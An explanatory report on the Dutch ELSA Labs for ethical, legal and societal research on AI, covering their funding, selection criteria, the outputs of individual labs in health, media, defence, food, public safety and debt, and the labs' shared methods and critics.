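# The Dutch ELSA Labs for responsible AI: outputs, evaluations and influence

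## What the ELSA Labs are and who pays for them

An ELSA Lab is a Dutch research consortium that studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of artificial intelligence in concrete cases. Its researchers work with companies, public bodies and citizens. The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), a public-private body now called AI Coalition 4 NL, developed the concept. Since 2022 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) has awarded grants to eleven of these labs.

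Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam leads the AI, Media & Democracy Lab, a fairly typical ELSA Lab. Its partners include the broadcasters RTL and BBC, the publisher DPG Media, the City of Amsterdam and the Dutch Media Authority. According to NL AIC, the lab studies how AI affects the democratic role of the media. It also develops and tests AI applications, along with ethical and legal frameworks for using them.

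This double task makes a lab's record hard to judge. Its publications are easy to count, but it is much harder to establish that a newsroom now uses AI differently because of the lab, especially when the newsroom belongs to the consortium and has its own reasons to call the project a success. Much of the evidence also comes from the labs themselves or their funders. It helps to distinguish output (what a lab produces) from uptake (an organisation's use of that output) and effect (a demonstrated change in how someone builds or uses an AI system).

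### From the genome project to AI

ELSA research is much older than the labs. In July 2021, NL AIC published a position paper, *Elsa labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI*, edited by Helberger, Anne Fleur van Veenstra and Liesbet van Zoonen. It traces the term to the human genome project of the 1990s, whose researchers felt a need to include societal questions in their biological research. Similar work followed on nanotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics.

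The editors acknowledge that this work attracted criticism. Researchers in Norwegian technology programmes complained that ELSA projects were too often added to give legitimacy to a programme whose design was already fixed. Zwart and Nelis, writing about genomics in 2009, saw a risk that ELSA researchers would become "handmaidens" of new technologies. They quoted an earlier description of ELSA as "a rhetorical device used to gain support among policymakers and funders".

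European funders later switched to another term for bringing social concerns into research, responsible research and innovation (RRI). Its supporters argued that RRI treats innovation as a repeated exchange among many parties, whereas ELSA assumed a straight line from design to use. Other scholars saw little difference and thought researchers had mostly adapted to the language of the funding programmes. The Dutch labs kept the name ELSA but adopted much of what RRI's supporters wanted.

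Emile Aarts, who chaired the coalition's working group on human-centric AI from the start, told NL AIC that the idea for the labs came from Digital Society, a joint programme of the Dutch universities. According to NL AIC, the coalition began working with the idea at the end of 2019. In 2020, Aarts and a few colleagues wrote a manifesto with seven criteria for a lab, and the first labs started at the end of that year.

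By the time the position paper appeared, the National Growth Fund, a government fund for long-term economic growth, had reserved about €10 million for ELSA Labs within AiNed, its AI programme. The fund recommended two models for the work. Societal Readiness Levels rate how prepared society is for a technology, and Pathways to Impact map the route from research to results. The paper's editors considered both somewhat out of date because both assume that progress is linear, and they preferred continuous learning. That is reasonable for a technology whose uses keep changing after its introduction, but the paper proposes no other measure of impact.

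### The seven criteria

The position paper closes with the requirements that a consortium must meet to count as an ELSA Lab:

1. The lab addresses a societally relevant issue. The goal is sustainable prosperity in the broadest sense, with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as examples.
2. It collects validated and documented insights together with various stakeholders, which should allow others to check and reuse them.
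3. It develops solutions through design thinking, which here means trying them out in real settings and improving them in repeated rounds.
4. It uses data-heavy and algorithmic methods, so a lab has to work with the technology as well as comment on it.
5. All four parties of the "quadruple helix" (researchers, companies, government, and citizens or civil society) share equal responsibility for developing and coordinating the work.
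6. It has a communication policy for sharing insights and solutions with stakeholders and the wider public.
7. It takes responsibility for scaling up its solutions so that they have an impact on society.

The editors knew that equal responsibility is a lot to ask of citizens. They point out that people who join such projects tend to be those with the time, means and interest, and that a meaningful debate about AI takes basic knowledge that many citizens probably lack. The duty to scale up matters most for judging the labs, because it makes influence on society part of the definition. A lab that published excellent research but did nothing more with it would fall short of the coalition's own criteria.

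### A label is not a grant

The coalition recognises planned labs with the NL AIC Label. NL AIC describes the label as a quality mark that gives no right to funding, and says it has no role in how NWO allocates its grants. The first six labs to receive the label dealt with poverty and debt, healthy living, learning with AI, public policy, digital models of cities, and media and democracy. Only the media and democracy lab appears under the same name among the five labs that NWO funded in 2022. NL AIC later announced three more labelled labs, including one on public safety that also won an NWO grant.

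A lab can receive the ELSA label long before it receives any funding. The University of Amsterdam's *ELSA status for AI for Health Equity Lab* (2024) reported in January 2024 that the lab had the label, and the grant followed in March 2025.

In July 2021 the working group aimed to create 25 labs by 2027. When Aarts stepped down as chair, after a little over three years, he spoke of an active community of more than twenty. Only six had the funding that put them in the first network. NWO funded five and the Interior Ministry funded one. The count of more than twenty therefore includes many consortia that had recognition and plans but no comparable research budget.

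### The first six funded labs

NWO announced its first five grants on 28 January 2022. They totalled more than €10.9 million, according to NWO's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022). That averages about €2.2 million per lab. The projects run for five to six years, so most should end in 2027 or 2028. Five ministries had initiated the call, and an independent NWO committee assessed the proposals.

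Besides the media lab, the money went to four consortia. ELSA Lab Defence set out to build an "independent and consultative ecosystem" for the responsible use of military AI. The Ministry of Defence is a partner in the lab and was one of the ministries behind the call, so the claim of independence deserves scrutiny. AI-MAPS studies AI in public safety, and its many partners include the national police, Google and Deloitte. The food lab at Wageningen University promised a lab methodology and several case studies in which it would help redesign AI systems, and it planned to continue as an independent hub after the project. The health lab in the Northern Netherlands promised an online ELSA tool and a particular focus on people of low socioeconomic status.

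The sixth lab, on poverty and debt, aims to use data science and AI to reduce or prevent problematic debts. It is the one lab the Interior Ministry funds.

### The AiNed labs

The next round drew on the National Growth Fund and took longer than planned. In January 2023, according to Holland High Tech, NWO expected to open a call within months, with about €8 million for four projects. By 2024 the budget was €6.8 million, according to the trade publication Computable, and applicants had to choose one of four fields: health and care, mobility and logistics, technical industry, or energy and sustainability.

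NWO announced the results on 28 March 2025. It funded four projects, according to Radboud University's *NWO grants for research into ethical AI in healthcare*. Radboud leads one, which investigates what conditions AI systems for supporting medical decisions must meet before doctors can rely on them. Another examines whether medical AI works fairly for groups that are poorly represented in health data. University of Amsterdam's *NWO grant for UvA ELSA Lab AI for Health Equity* (2025) lists that project's planned outputs as guidelines, methods and recommendations. The third concerns manufacturing and has thirteen industrial partners, according to University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025). None of the three universities names the fourth project.

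Two more labs were announced in January 2026. They appear to be the two additional projects in the same call mentioned in an NWO headline, which the grant-search site Granted AI reproduces. AI4ES works on energy and sustainability, and University of Twente's *AI4ES project awarded National Growth Fund Grant to advance responsible AI* describes it as the first ELSA Lab in its field. VAMAI studies whose values medical AI should reflect. It grew out of a small seed grant from EWUU (2026), an alliance of institutions in Eindhoven, Wageningen and Utrecht.

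The table lists the ten NWO-funded labs whose names are known. The funding figure for the health lab in the north comes from UMCG's *Network project 'Generating impact with ELSA labs' honoured by NWO*.

| Lab | Leader | Announced | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA Lab Defence | J. van Diggelen, TNO | January 2022 | part of €10.9m |
| AI-MAPS (public safety) | G. Jacobs, Erasmus University Rotterdam | January 2022 | part of €10.9m |
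| AI, Media & Democracy Lab | N. Helberger, University of Amsterdam | January 2022 | part of €10.9m |
| AI for Sustainable Food Systems | V. Blok, Wageningen University | January 2022 | part of €10.9m |
| ELSA AI Lab Northern Netherlands (health) | M. Plantinga, University Medical Center Groningen | January 2022 | over €2m of the €10.9m |
| Technical Industry | M. Cao, University of Groningen | March 2025 | €2.4m total budget |
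| AI for Health Equity | A. de Ruijter and J. van Weert, University of Amsterdam | March 2025 | €2.3m |
| Clinical Decision Support Systems | J. Kwisthout, Radboud University | March 2025 | €1.7m |
| AI4ES (energy) | T. Hoppe, University of Twente | January 2026 | €3.7m total budget, €1.7m of it from NWO |
| VAMAI (medical AI) | K. Jongsma, UMC Utrecht | January 2026 | €2.3m total budget |

Some of the AiNed amounts include co-funders' money, while others cover only NWO's grant. Of the €3.7 million for the energy lab, co-funders pay €2 million and NWO pays €1.7 million. Radboud's grant is also €1.7 million, and the €6.8 million budget split four ways comes to the same amount. NWO therefore probably pays about €1.7 million per lab, and the higher figures probably include partners' money, although both Radboud and the University of Amsterdam present the €2.3 million for the health equity lab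 as coming from NWO. At €1.7 million each, the six AiNed labs would cost NWO about €10.2 million, close to what the Growth Fund had set aside in 2021.

The Growth Fund's dates are harder to reconcile with NWO's. In its annual report for 2025, the fund (Nationaal Groeifonds in Dutch) states that grant decisions for four ELSA Labs went out in the first quarter of 2026. But NWO had announced four labs a year earlier, with Radboud's due to start in September 2025, and it announced only two new ones in January 2026.

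The report gives the same quarter for AiNed's innovation labs, a separate type of project. But Rijksdienst voor Ondernemend Nederland's *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (2025), the government enterprise agency's decision on one such lab, is dated 20 November 2025. The fund takes most of its project information from ministries and that agency, and the report probably gives an imprecise date for grants that NWO had already awarded, though it could be referring to a later administrative step. NWO's dates are the better guide to when the ELSA Labs started.

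According to the report, AiNed has €189 million in total for 2021 to 2030, so the ELSA Labs account for roughly a twentieth of it.

### What the grants asked for

The 2022 call asked for research that supports technological innovation. According to NL AIC's summary, the innovations had to safeguard public values and constitutional rights, respect and, where possible, strengthen human rights, and have public support. The funded labs also had to propose a joint network project to generalise their results, scale up their solutions and produce a blueprint for future labs.

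The AiNed call kept much of this. According to Radboud University, projects had to study the technology together with its ethical, legal and societal aspects, base AI on public values and human rights, and develop and test frameworks and guidelines. ILLC's *NGF AiNed ELSA Labs* gives the overarching question as what specific case studies can teach that is "scalable and generalisable". Each lab would therefore have to produce something useful beyond its own partners.

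Business had a larger role in the AiNed round. The first five labs responded to demand from public parties, but for this round NWO planned that at least half of the labs would take up questions from companies developing AI for the market. Computable reported that every proposal had to show a clear economic impact. Some of the labs' descriptions of themselves reflect this change. The Groningen consortium says the societal problem it addresses is the slow adoption of AI in Dutch manufacturing, which it attributes to complex ELSA considerations. The energy lab, which runs from September 2026 to August 2030, lists attracting investment in AI among its contributions, according to 4TU.Ethics' *ELSA AI Lab for Energy and Sustainability*. Both aims come close to the handmaiden role that worried Zwart and Nelis, though neither rules out critical research.

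These descriptions of the two calls include requests for knowledge, tested frameworks and support for innovation, but do not mention evidence that a company or public body changed an AI system because of a lab's work.

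## What the first six funded labs have produced

About halfway through their grants, the six labs described their work in *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI*, a joint ELSA Labs magazine whose second edition came out in 2024. The magazine is partly promotional and covers methods in far more detail than results. The PhD candidates whose starting dates it gives joined the labs in 2022 or 2023. A Dutch PhD normally takes about four years, so most of their theses would be due in 2026 or 2027. Researchers from the defence lab have also published longer papers that together cover one method from the idea to a first test.

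### Health

The health lab's main planned product is an online tool to guide people through the ethical, legal and societal questions that medical AI raises. In 2024 the researchers were still developing it with its future users, and the lab's own page, UMCG's *ELSA AI lab Northern Netherlands (ELSA-NN)*, also describes it as work in progress. The lab has more than 20 researchers from three institutions, and its four use cases involve genetic data, monitoring data, personal health data and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones).

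One of the PhD candidates, Sara Soriano Longarón, is studying what makes the public accept medical AI and what information people need about it. Her first study is an online survey in the Netherlands. It measures participants' personality traits, general attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, then asks them to evaluate one randomly assigned use case from the lab. Because the use cases are assigned at random, if people are more willing to accept AI that uses monitoring data than AI that uses genetic data, the application itself probably explains the difference. The survey provides weaker evidence about the role of knowledge, because people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many ways.

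An online survey may also miss some people of low socioeconomic status, the group the lab promised to focus on. The magazine does not give the survey's sample size or results.

The lab's school programme, "Your Technology of Tomorrow", travels in the University of Groningen's science truck. The lab says it visits over 100 schools and reaches 25,000 students a year. That is a large audience for a research consortium, though the figure doesn't measure what the students learned. A smaller project, by Judith van der Elst of the Minerva Art Academy, examines whether artists can change the questions that AI researchers ask. Van der Elst plans to produce artworks, an exhibition and guidelines for such collaborations.

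### Media and democracy

ChatGPT appeared during the media lab's first year, and the researchers changed their plans to study it. They analysed the ethical guidelines on generative AI that media organisations around the world had drafted, and published the analysis online. They also ran a large survey of citizens' attitudes to AI in journalism and held workshops with media partners about what the partners needed from AI. The magazine reports no findings from the survey.

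Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency obligations for AI, and Karthikeya Venkatraj, a researcher at the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, is working on how news organisations can tell their audiences when they use it. His project first held focus groups to find out what citizens want to know. The results feed into design sessions in which media partners help create and test prototypes. The disclosures have to be informative and distract as little as possible. These aims conflict because a short label may tell readers almost nothing about what the AI did, and readers can easily skip a full explanation.

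In 2024 the lab was also building a "sandbox", a protected environment where media professionals can try out AI tools, especially systems that recommend content. Anna Schjøtt Hansen, an affiliated PhD candidate, and Hannes Cools studied how the BBC makes decisions about AI.

### Defence

The defence lab works on military AI for early warning against cognitive warfare, non-lethal autonomous robots and decision support, according to *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023), a 4TU.Ethics and Technology post by lab member Ivana Akrum. The post also sketches a first method for designing such systems. Designers identify a value such as safety, translate it into norms and then translate the norms into technical requirements. There is no single correct translation, so Akrum asks designers to record their choices and reasons for others to review.

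The lab has since released a report on its website about design methodologies for the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI, now in version 1.1. It has also released a publication on introducing an autonomous military device in line with international humanitarian law. In 2023 it held workshops at an international conference in The Hague and with NATO in London. TU Delft's *ELSA Lab DEFENCE* announces that the lab will become an independent agency giving tailored advice on military AI. The project runs until 2027, according to Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence*.

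*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) presents the most general method, which connects four loops for governance, design, development and operation. Rules shape the design, the design shapes what engineers build, and experience at each stage feeds back into the stages above it. In the paper's fictional example, a base suffers repeated car bomb attacks, so the commander installs rapid-fire guns at the gate, which a guard can order to fire at an approaching vehicle. The guard has very little time to judge whether the driver is an attacker, and people may be in the line of fire. Much therefore depends on choices others made months earlier, such as where the guns may fire and how much they may do automatically. The scenario explains the method well but does not test whether the loops would prevent a wrongful death.

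### How a team design pattern works

A team design pattern is a reusable template for dividing work between people and machines. Its main purpose in this research is to secure meaningful human control, which Heijnen and colleagues describe as the requirement that people remain in control of, and morally responsible for, military operations involving AI. Governments and armed forces often endorse this principle, but it does not specify what engineers should build.

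An early version appeared in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), which applies some of its methods to an imagined search and rescue task with soldiers and robots. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) sets out five patterns. Jurriaan van Diggelen leads the defence lab, but his two co-authors on the 2025 paper work at the University of New South Wales and the paper does not mention the lab, so the lab can claim only part of the credit.

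| Pattern | Who does what | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time control | One operator directs the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the situation, including its moral and legal side | A small reconnaissance drone |
| 2. Distributed real-time control | Several operators share control | A complete picture between them | The Reaper drone and its crew on the ground |
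| 3. Prior control | A person gives exact instructions, which the machine carries out later | The ability to foresee what the machine will encounter | The Harpy, a munition that searches for a radar and attacks it |
| 4. Goal-based control | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the machine will behave | Fictional "slaughterbots" that find and kill people by their faces |
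| 5. Human-machine teaming | People and machines share a task and coordinate when necessary | Justified trust in the machine as a teammate | Two soldiers and two robot dogs searching a house |

Applying the patterns can rule out a weapon. For example, an operator of slaughterbots would have to know how they treat bystanders, people who look alike and partly hidden faces. Van Diggelen and his co-authors think an operator is unlikely to know this, and conclude that the weapon is insufficiently controllable and unethical.

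Their treatment of the Harpy is more debatable. The weapon can search for up to two hours without human intervention, yet they argue that the person who launched it is still in control if that person correctly foresaw the circumstances of the attack. The two-hour limit makes those circumstances easier to foresee, as does keeping the weapon out of cities. But an operator cannot be sure of having foreseen everything until the attack is over. If two operators gave identical instructions with equal care, and something unexpected happened to one of the weapons, only the other operator would have had meaningful control by this standard.

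The paper also does not fully resolve a conflict in how to choose between the patterns. Fast operations, radio silence, poor connections and large numbers of machines are reasons to give instructions in advance, while unpredictable and risky situations are reasons to keep a person in direct control. In war, these conditions often occur together. The fifth pattern is meant to resolve this conflict, but in 2024 van Diggelen and his co-authors did not think AI was good enough at teamwork to make it feasible. Newer models may have changed the technical part of that judgement, but soldiers would still have to come to trust them.

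The most detailed example is newer and concerns a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) starts from a NASA scale with eight levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 8 the person only assigns a mission. The team, which includes defence lab member Mark Neerincx, first designed a pattern at level 4, where the system proposes tasks and the operator selects one. They designed a second at level 6, where the system chooses and carries out tasks towards the operator's goals, and the operator can intervene only once the system has started.

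Two experts in naval operations tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was clearly better throughout. The researchers therefore combined them, with a different division of work at each of four steps:

1. **Observe.** The system collects and filters sensor data and puts the most important detections first. The operator can call up the details.
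2. **Orient.** The system suggests what each detection means and explains why. The operator can check this against the unfiltered data.
3. **Decide.** The system ranks the possible actions and gives its reasons. The operator can overrule the ranking or create a different action.
4. **Act.** The system carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way. Safety-critical or escalatory actions require the operator's approval.

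This division is meant to let one person supervise several boats without losing control of the most important decisions. That person must read raw sensor data, compare options under time pressure and remember which tasks the system is doing alone. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that operators may lose track of who is in control. Operators may also rely too heavily on the system's early interpretation and, if it is wrong, choose between options based on a mistake they never noticed.

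The approval step has a more serious weakness. In the detailed design, the system may carry out a safety-critical action after the operator explicitly approves it or after a visible countdown runs out. An operator who is overloaded, distracted or unsure could therefore allow an escalation by doing nothing. The operator has only a veto, which is a much weaker protection than requiring consent, especially under the time pressure the researchers designed the system for. Removing the countdown for these actions would fix the problem, but the boats would then sometimes wait when a quick response was necessary.

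Two more experts evaluated the combined version and also preferred different levels of automation for different steps. Four experts are enough to improve a design, but far too few to establish that it keeps operators in control. The study reports which arrangement the experts preferred but does not measure whether they made better decisions with it. The interfaces are prototypes, and the researchers classify the detailed approval design as a "concept".

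### Sustainable food

The food lab sets up temporarily wherever its cases are, such as in a technical laboratory or on a farm. One case is an AI system that uses milking robots to help diagnose medical problems in cows. The lab wants the system to work efficiently, support farmers and improve animal welfare. These goals can conflict. For example, a more sensitive system might catch more sick cows but also send the farmer more false alarms.

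Luuk Stellinga, a PhD candidate since September 2022, studies the assumptions behind the phrase "human-centred AI", including the place it leaves for animals and the natural environment. The question is relevant here because a milking robot could serve the farmer well and still be bad for the cow. It is also awkward for the labs, whose funding programme has "human-centred AI" in its title. The work so far is philosophical, based on close interpretation of concepts, with more interviews or similar research to follow.

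Stellinga also works on the ethics of a smart tray that tracks how fast people eat. The tray measures changes in weight and uses cameras to analyse eating behaviour. Another PhD candidate, Florian Walter, works on the engineering. Guido Camps, the senior researcher on the project, told the ELSA Labs' magazine that the team had identified privacy and consent as key concerns, and had found that people would need clear information about the monitoring before they trusted it.

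Camps added that the privacy concerns can affect whether the tray stores its data locally, in the cloud or not at all. Each option requires a different technical design, so ethical research could change the product. Camps did not say which option the team chose, or whether it would have chosen differently without the ethicists. The tray was still in development in 2024.

### Public safety

AI MAPS usually begins with one piece of technology, such as a smart lamp post. The researchers ask who makes it, who decided to install it, who uses it and what problem it is meant to solve. The systems they have in mind can be quite intrusive. The 2023 edition of *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI* mentions existing approaches in Dutch cities that use algorithms to look for unusual patterns in video of neighbourhood gatherings and to detect rising tension in social media groups.

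For the lab's first case, the researchers studied the climate protests in The Hague, where Extinction Rebellion was blocking roads. Majsa Storbeck says they observed the blockades and worked alongside the police, with liaison officers in the field and with officers at headquarters who gather open-source intelligence. They then interviewed activists and police officers and shared each group's insights with the other. By the end of 2023 they had done about 45 interviews.

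Few researchers get to see the police's use of AI from both sides, and the exchange between the groups could expose claims that one group alone would not challenge. But the national police are a partner in AI MAPS, so activists may be careful about what they tell someone who has been working with the officers watching them. Storbeck describes the fieldwork in detail in the 2024 magazine but reports no findings from it. The promised result is a set of recommendations for fair and accountable surveillance.

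The lab has since moved towards research in which residents help decide what to study. Storbeck wants to treat them as "co-researchers" and formulate questions about safety with a neighbourhood. A PhD candidate, Marlon Kruizinga, compares the ethical views of different groups through observation, interviews and workshops, and hopes to bring those groups into dialogue. The lab is also developing its own version of the ELSA method, ELSTA, which adds technology to the ethical, legal and societal aspects.

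### Poverty and debt

People with money problems may be ashamed to discuss them with a researcher. Steffi Kohl of Zuyd University of Applied Sciences therefore uses cultural probes, creative tasks through which participants record their habits, routines and values. Citizens and community organisations help design the tasks and interpret the answers. Kohl hopes this approach will avoid some of the stigma of ordinary interviews. The planned product is a guide to using cultural probes in sensitive research. The 2024 magazine does not report how many people took part or what they revealed.

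The lab's technical work concerns early warning of debt. A landlord, an energy company and a health insurer may each see one missed payment, while only the combination shows that a household is in trouble. Sharing all that information would be a serious invasion of privacy. The lab is working with three techniques that could reduce the problem:

- **Secure multi-party computation** lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.
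- **Federated learning** trains a shared model while each organisation keeps its own records.
- **Self-sovereign identity** lets people hold their own digital credentials and decide what to disclose.

These techniques protect the data, but they do not determine what should happen after a warning. The same signal could lead to an early offer of help or to a stricter payment demand, and a household might not want to be flagged at all. The lab's ethical research could help decide how warnings should be used. Cassy Juhasz, a PhD candidate since October 2023, is developing this research by trying out ethical tools in the lab's projects, discussing the results and revising both the tools and the projects. In 2024 the lab listed the privacy techniques among its methods but did not present a finished warning system.

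### The first of the newer labs

According to the University of Groningen's *Our challenge is to de-risk the use of AI in Dutch industry*, the lab for technical industry, one of those funded in 2025, plans to fund a PhD candidate in the law faculty and study practical cases with companies such as Philips. If Philips or another partner changed an AI system on the lab's advice, that would be evidence that the lab had an effect. The first six labs' papers, prototypes and fieldwork cannot provide such evidence by themselves.

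## The labs' joint work on method, and its critics

The six labs' work ranges from naval interfaces to interviews with climate protesters. A network project, "Generating impact with ELSA labs", is meant to identify what they have in common. NWO funded it in 2022, and Mirjam Plantinga, who leads the health lab in Groningen, runs it with Maurice Groten. The partners are the institutions that lead the five NWO-funded labs, plus the Brightlands Smart Services Campus in Heerlen, where the poverty and debt lab is based.

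According to UMCG, the project will lay the foundations for a learning network and turn the labs' lessons into a blueprint, a set of principles on cooperation, methods, impact and sustainability. New labs could then build on the existing labs' experience instead of inventing their own approach.

As of December 2026, the network does not appear to have published the blueprint. The labs were already developing it in early 2023, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *The importance of a human-centric approach to AI*. In 2024 Vincent Blok, who leads the food lab, wrote in the second edition of the labs' magazine that the focus was "now on creating a blueprint". Brightlands publishes the magazine with the Netherlands AI Coalition.

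In a more recent call for journal articles, 4TU.Ethics' *How can Ethical, Legal, and Social Aspects (ELSA) approaches operationalise Responsible AI?* (deadline 27 September 2026), Blok and his colleagues Hao Wang and Mark Ryan still ask, "What exactly constitutes the ELSA methodology?" The question suggests that the labs have not yet agreed on an answer, but it doesn't prove that the blueprint is unfinished, because academics often put open questions in such calls.

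### Two conferences and three magazines

The first national conference took place at the Brightlands campus on 1 December 2022, with 22 labs. Several Belgian and German labs also presented their work, and Emile Aarts said the Dutch labs wanted to hold a European summit. A researcher then new to the defence lab later wrote in a post for 4TU.Ethics that they had thought developing an "ELSA methodology" was the defence lab's own idea, until a presentation by the poverty lab showed that "we all kind of want to do more or less the same thing". The defence lab had already held its grant for ten months, which suggests that the labs needed a network.

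The magazine has appeared once a year since 2023. In the first edition, the Netherlands AI Coalition explained that it had also used its seven criteria to compare the proposed labs and look for overlaps and gaps between them. The 2024 edition covers methods, and the third covers collaboration. In the third, each lab gives space to at least one of its partners, according to the summary by Plantinga, Aarts and colleagues (2025) in *ELSA Labs Magazine 3*. That edition also includes an interview with a citizen representative. The partners' accounts are welcome, but partners are unlikely to criticise a lab harshly in its own pages.

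The labs discussed their methods most thoroughly at a conference in Wageningen on 13 June 2024. Twenty-eight researchers from the six labs took part in workshops on identifying ethical, legal and societal issues, involving stakeholders, and translating solutions into law and policy. They concluded that no single method fits every lab.

That is sensible, since a method for designing a weapon interface may be useless for talking to people in debt, but it limits what a blueprint can prescribe. The researchers instead settled on a few common principles, which are to tackle major societal problems, involve a wide range of stakeholders, and work experimentally in repeated rounds. The coalition's 2021 criteria already included all three.

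The labs had several problems in common. Stakeholders with conflicting interests may not trust each other. Researchers often don't know enough about how an AI system will work to analyse it properly. And if nobody challenges unequal power between the participants, a project can end in ethics washing, in which an organisation uses ethics to look responsible without changing much.

The researchers advised building long-term relationships, asking for as much technical detail as possible, and remaining distanced and critical. Doing all three at once is hard, because a company will probably share more with researchers it trusts, but researchers who depend on that trust may hesitate to publish something damaging.

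The conference also produced two proposed additions to the seven criteria. "Systemic anticipation" means looking beyond a particular AI system to its wider ethical, social and environmental effects. "Interdisciplinary collaboration" means technical and social scientists working together. Only the word "systemic" is new, since Zwart and Nelis had already listed anticipation and interdisciplinarity among four features of ELSA research in 2009, along with proximity to the scientists and interaction with the public.

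The poverty lab was less keen on early anticipation, reporting in the same magazine that raising questions too early can hinder innovation.

### Three levels of analysis

The food lab has done most of the published work on a general method. In *ELSA Labs for responsible AI* (2025), Wang, Blok and Van Hilten say that some existing approaches turn values into concrete designs but overlook power, while others encourage good discussions but rarely change a design. They present a work process for a version of the ELSA Lab that tries to combine both kinds of approach.

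Wang and Blok developed the idea further in a chapter for a Palgrave handbook, *Elsa labs as method to study AI-based systems* (2026). It distinguishes three levels:

- The **micro** level is the technology itself and the values that designers build into it.
- The **meso** level is the industry or sector, including who has power over whom.
- The **macro** level covers broader questions, such as professional identity, the meaning of work and even the meaning of life.

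The food lab's diagnostic milking robot is a good test case for this. According to Food Online (2024), Blok has asked whether farmers want such a system, who owns its data, and who is responsible if a cow stays ill or dies. These questions mostly start at the micro level, and the designers can deal with part of them, for example by deciding where to store the data and how certain the system must be before it alerts the farmer.

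The data become a meso-level problem when they leave the farm. In Wageningen University & Research's *NWO grant for project on Artificial Intelligence in Agri food*, project co-leader Simone van der Burg describes a farmer who shares daily milk output figures but does not want competitors to see them. Anonymous records would help, but they would not stop a manufacturer from learning more about dairy farming than any of its customers know, or make it easier for a farmer to switch brands. Those problems call for different contracts or rules. The lab's plans include changes to contracts, laws and social arrangements around an AI system, according to Wageningen University & Research's *NWO research project ethical legal social aspects ELSA of artificial intelligence*.

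At the macro level, the issue is what remains of a farmer's job when a machine milks the cows and judges their health. The farmer might have more time for the animals, or might slowly lose the ability to notice when one is sick. Van der Burg likewise asks what robots threaten and whether they could make work more meaningful.

The levels help researchers find problems that a design team would miss, but are less useful for deciding which of those problems a lab should take on. A robot manufacturer can change an alert, whereas no consortium member controls the dairy market or what farming means. Wang and Blok describe the method as developed and tested in the Netherlands. The most convincing test would be a case in which the meso or macro analysis led someone to change the robot, its contracts or its use.

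### ELSTA starts from the situation

Steen (2024) explains in *ELSTA and Transdisciplinary Collaboration* that AI MAPS adds technology as a fourth lens in ELSTA to take technology out of the centre. An ordinary impact assessment starts with a technology and looks for its effects on society, whereas ELSTA starts with a real situation and examines it from ethical, legal, social and technological points of view. The lab's first case was the climate protests in The Hague, where protesters, police and the city all used technology.

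The lab's later work in Lombardijen, a neighbourhood in the south of Rotterdam, shows more clearly what this adds. Between March 2024 and June 2025, four PhD candidates studied public safety there, each from one of the four perspectives. They describe the work in *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026). Crime in Lombardijen was stable, but residents felt much less safe than in 2018.

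On the legal side, the researchers found that residents expected too much of public cameras. Many were disappointed to learn that nobody may be watching the footage live. Many smart doorbells film public space, which breaks data protection law, yet the police routinely ask for the footage. In the workshops, the researchers could explain in one conversation what the law allows and what the cameras can do.

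Rubbish and greenery were high on residents' list of things that affected how safe they felt. A study that began with smart cameras could easily have missed this. Starting with residents' concerns therefore seems to matter more than the extra letter, because it lets researchers conclude that a problem has little to do with AI.

### Critics, mostly from the inside

Most of the published criticism comes from people who work in or near the labs. Wang is a postdoctoral researcher in Blok's food lab, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Hao Wang*. Ryan also works in Wageningen and often writes with Blok. Friso van Houdt writes for AI MAPS. They know the work well and can be frank, but they have a stake in the approach, and their criticism usually leads to an improved version of it. Independent scholarly criticism of the Dutch labs is hard to find, and the outside critics whom Wang, Ryan and van Houdt cite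 object to AI ethics, or to public participation, in general.

Wang and Blok, in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, worry that practical approaches to AI ethics, including the ELSA Labs, focus too narrowly on single applications. They borrow the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of someone who examines a birdcage one wire at a time and so never understands why the bird cannot fly away. Similarly, a team can remove bias from a dataset without addressing the inequality that produced the bias.

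The participants in Wageningen agreed that the labs have this tendency. The three levels are the main reply, but only a partial one. Wang and Blok define structural problems as the result of large-scale processes that no identifiable person or organisation directs. A lab can describe such a problem, but its partners may be unable to solve it, and some may profit from it.

In *What's Economics Got to Do with It?*, Ryan and Blok (2025) argue that it is unclear how the labs should deal with economics, even though companies do most AI research. They searched the literature and found 16 relevant publications on ELSA. Ten did not mention economics, three touched on it, and three argued for including it without explaining how. In four workshops with 32 AI professionals, however, economics was the most discussed topic, although the hosts had not raised it.

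Ryan and Blok want labs to study economic effects, involve companies and perhaps hire an economist, but they oppose making economics a fourth pillar beside ethics, law and society. They argue that ELSA exists to draw attention to what research programmes neglect, and that economics is not neglected.

That settles what to call the approach but leaves open what a lab should do when ethics and profit conflict. Much of Ryan and Blok's case rests on the hope that responsible AI is also good business. They suggest that an early ELSA analysis might have helped the American property company Zillow, whose pricing models led it to overpay for homes. This is speculative, since a lab could have made the models more transparent and still misjudged the housing market.

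In another of Ryan and Blok's examples, a company sells customers' data illegally because the profit exceeds the likely fine. This example is more difficult for them because no business case will persuade the company to stop. They accept that companies could use the approach for "ELSA-washing" and call for safeguards and red lines, but do not specify what these would be.

Participation carries a similar risk. Wang and Blok cite two outside critics. Mona Sloane uses the term "extractive participation" for projects that use people's labour to improve AI systems without proper credit or pay. Sherry Arnstein described participation in which citizens believe they have a say but have no real power. Both warnings apply to the labs because their partners include companies and the police.

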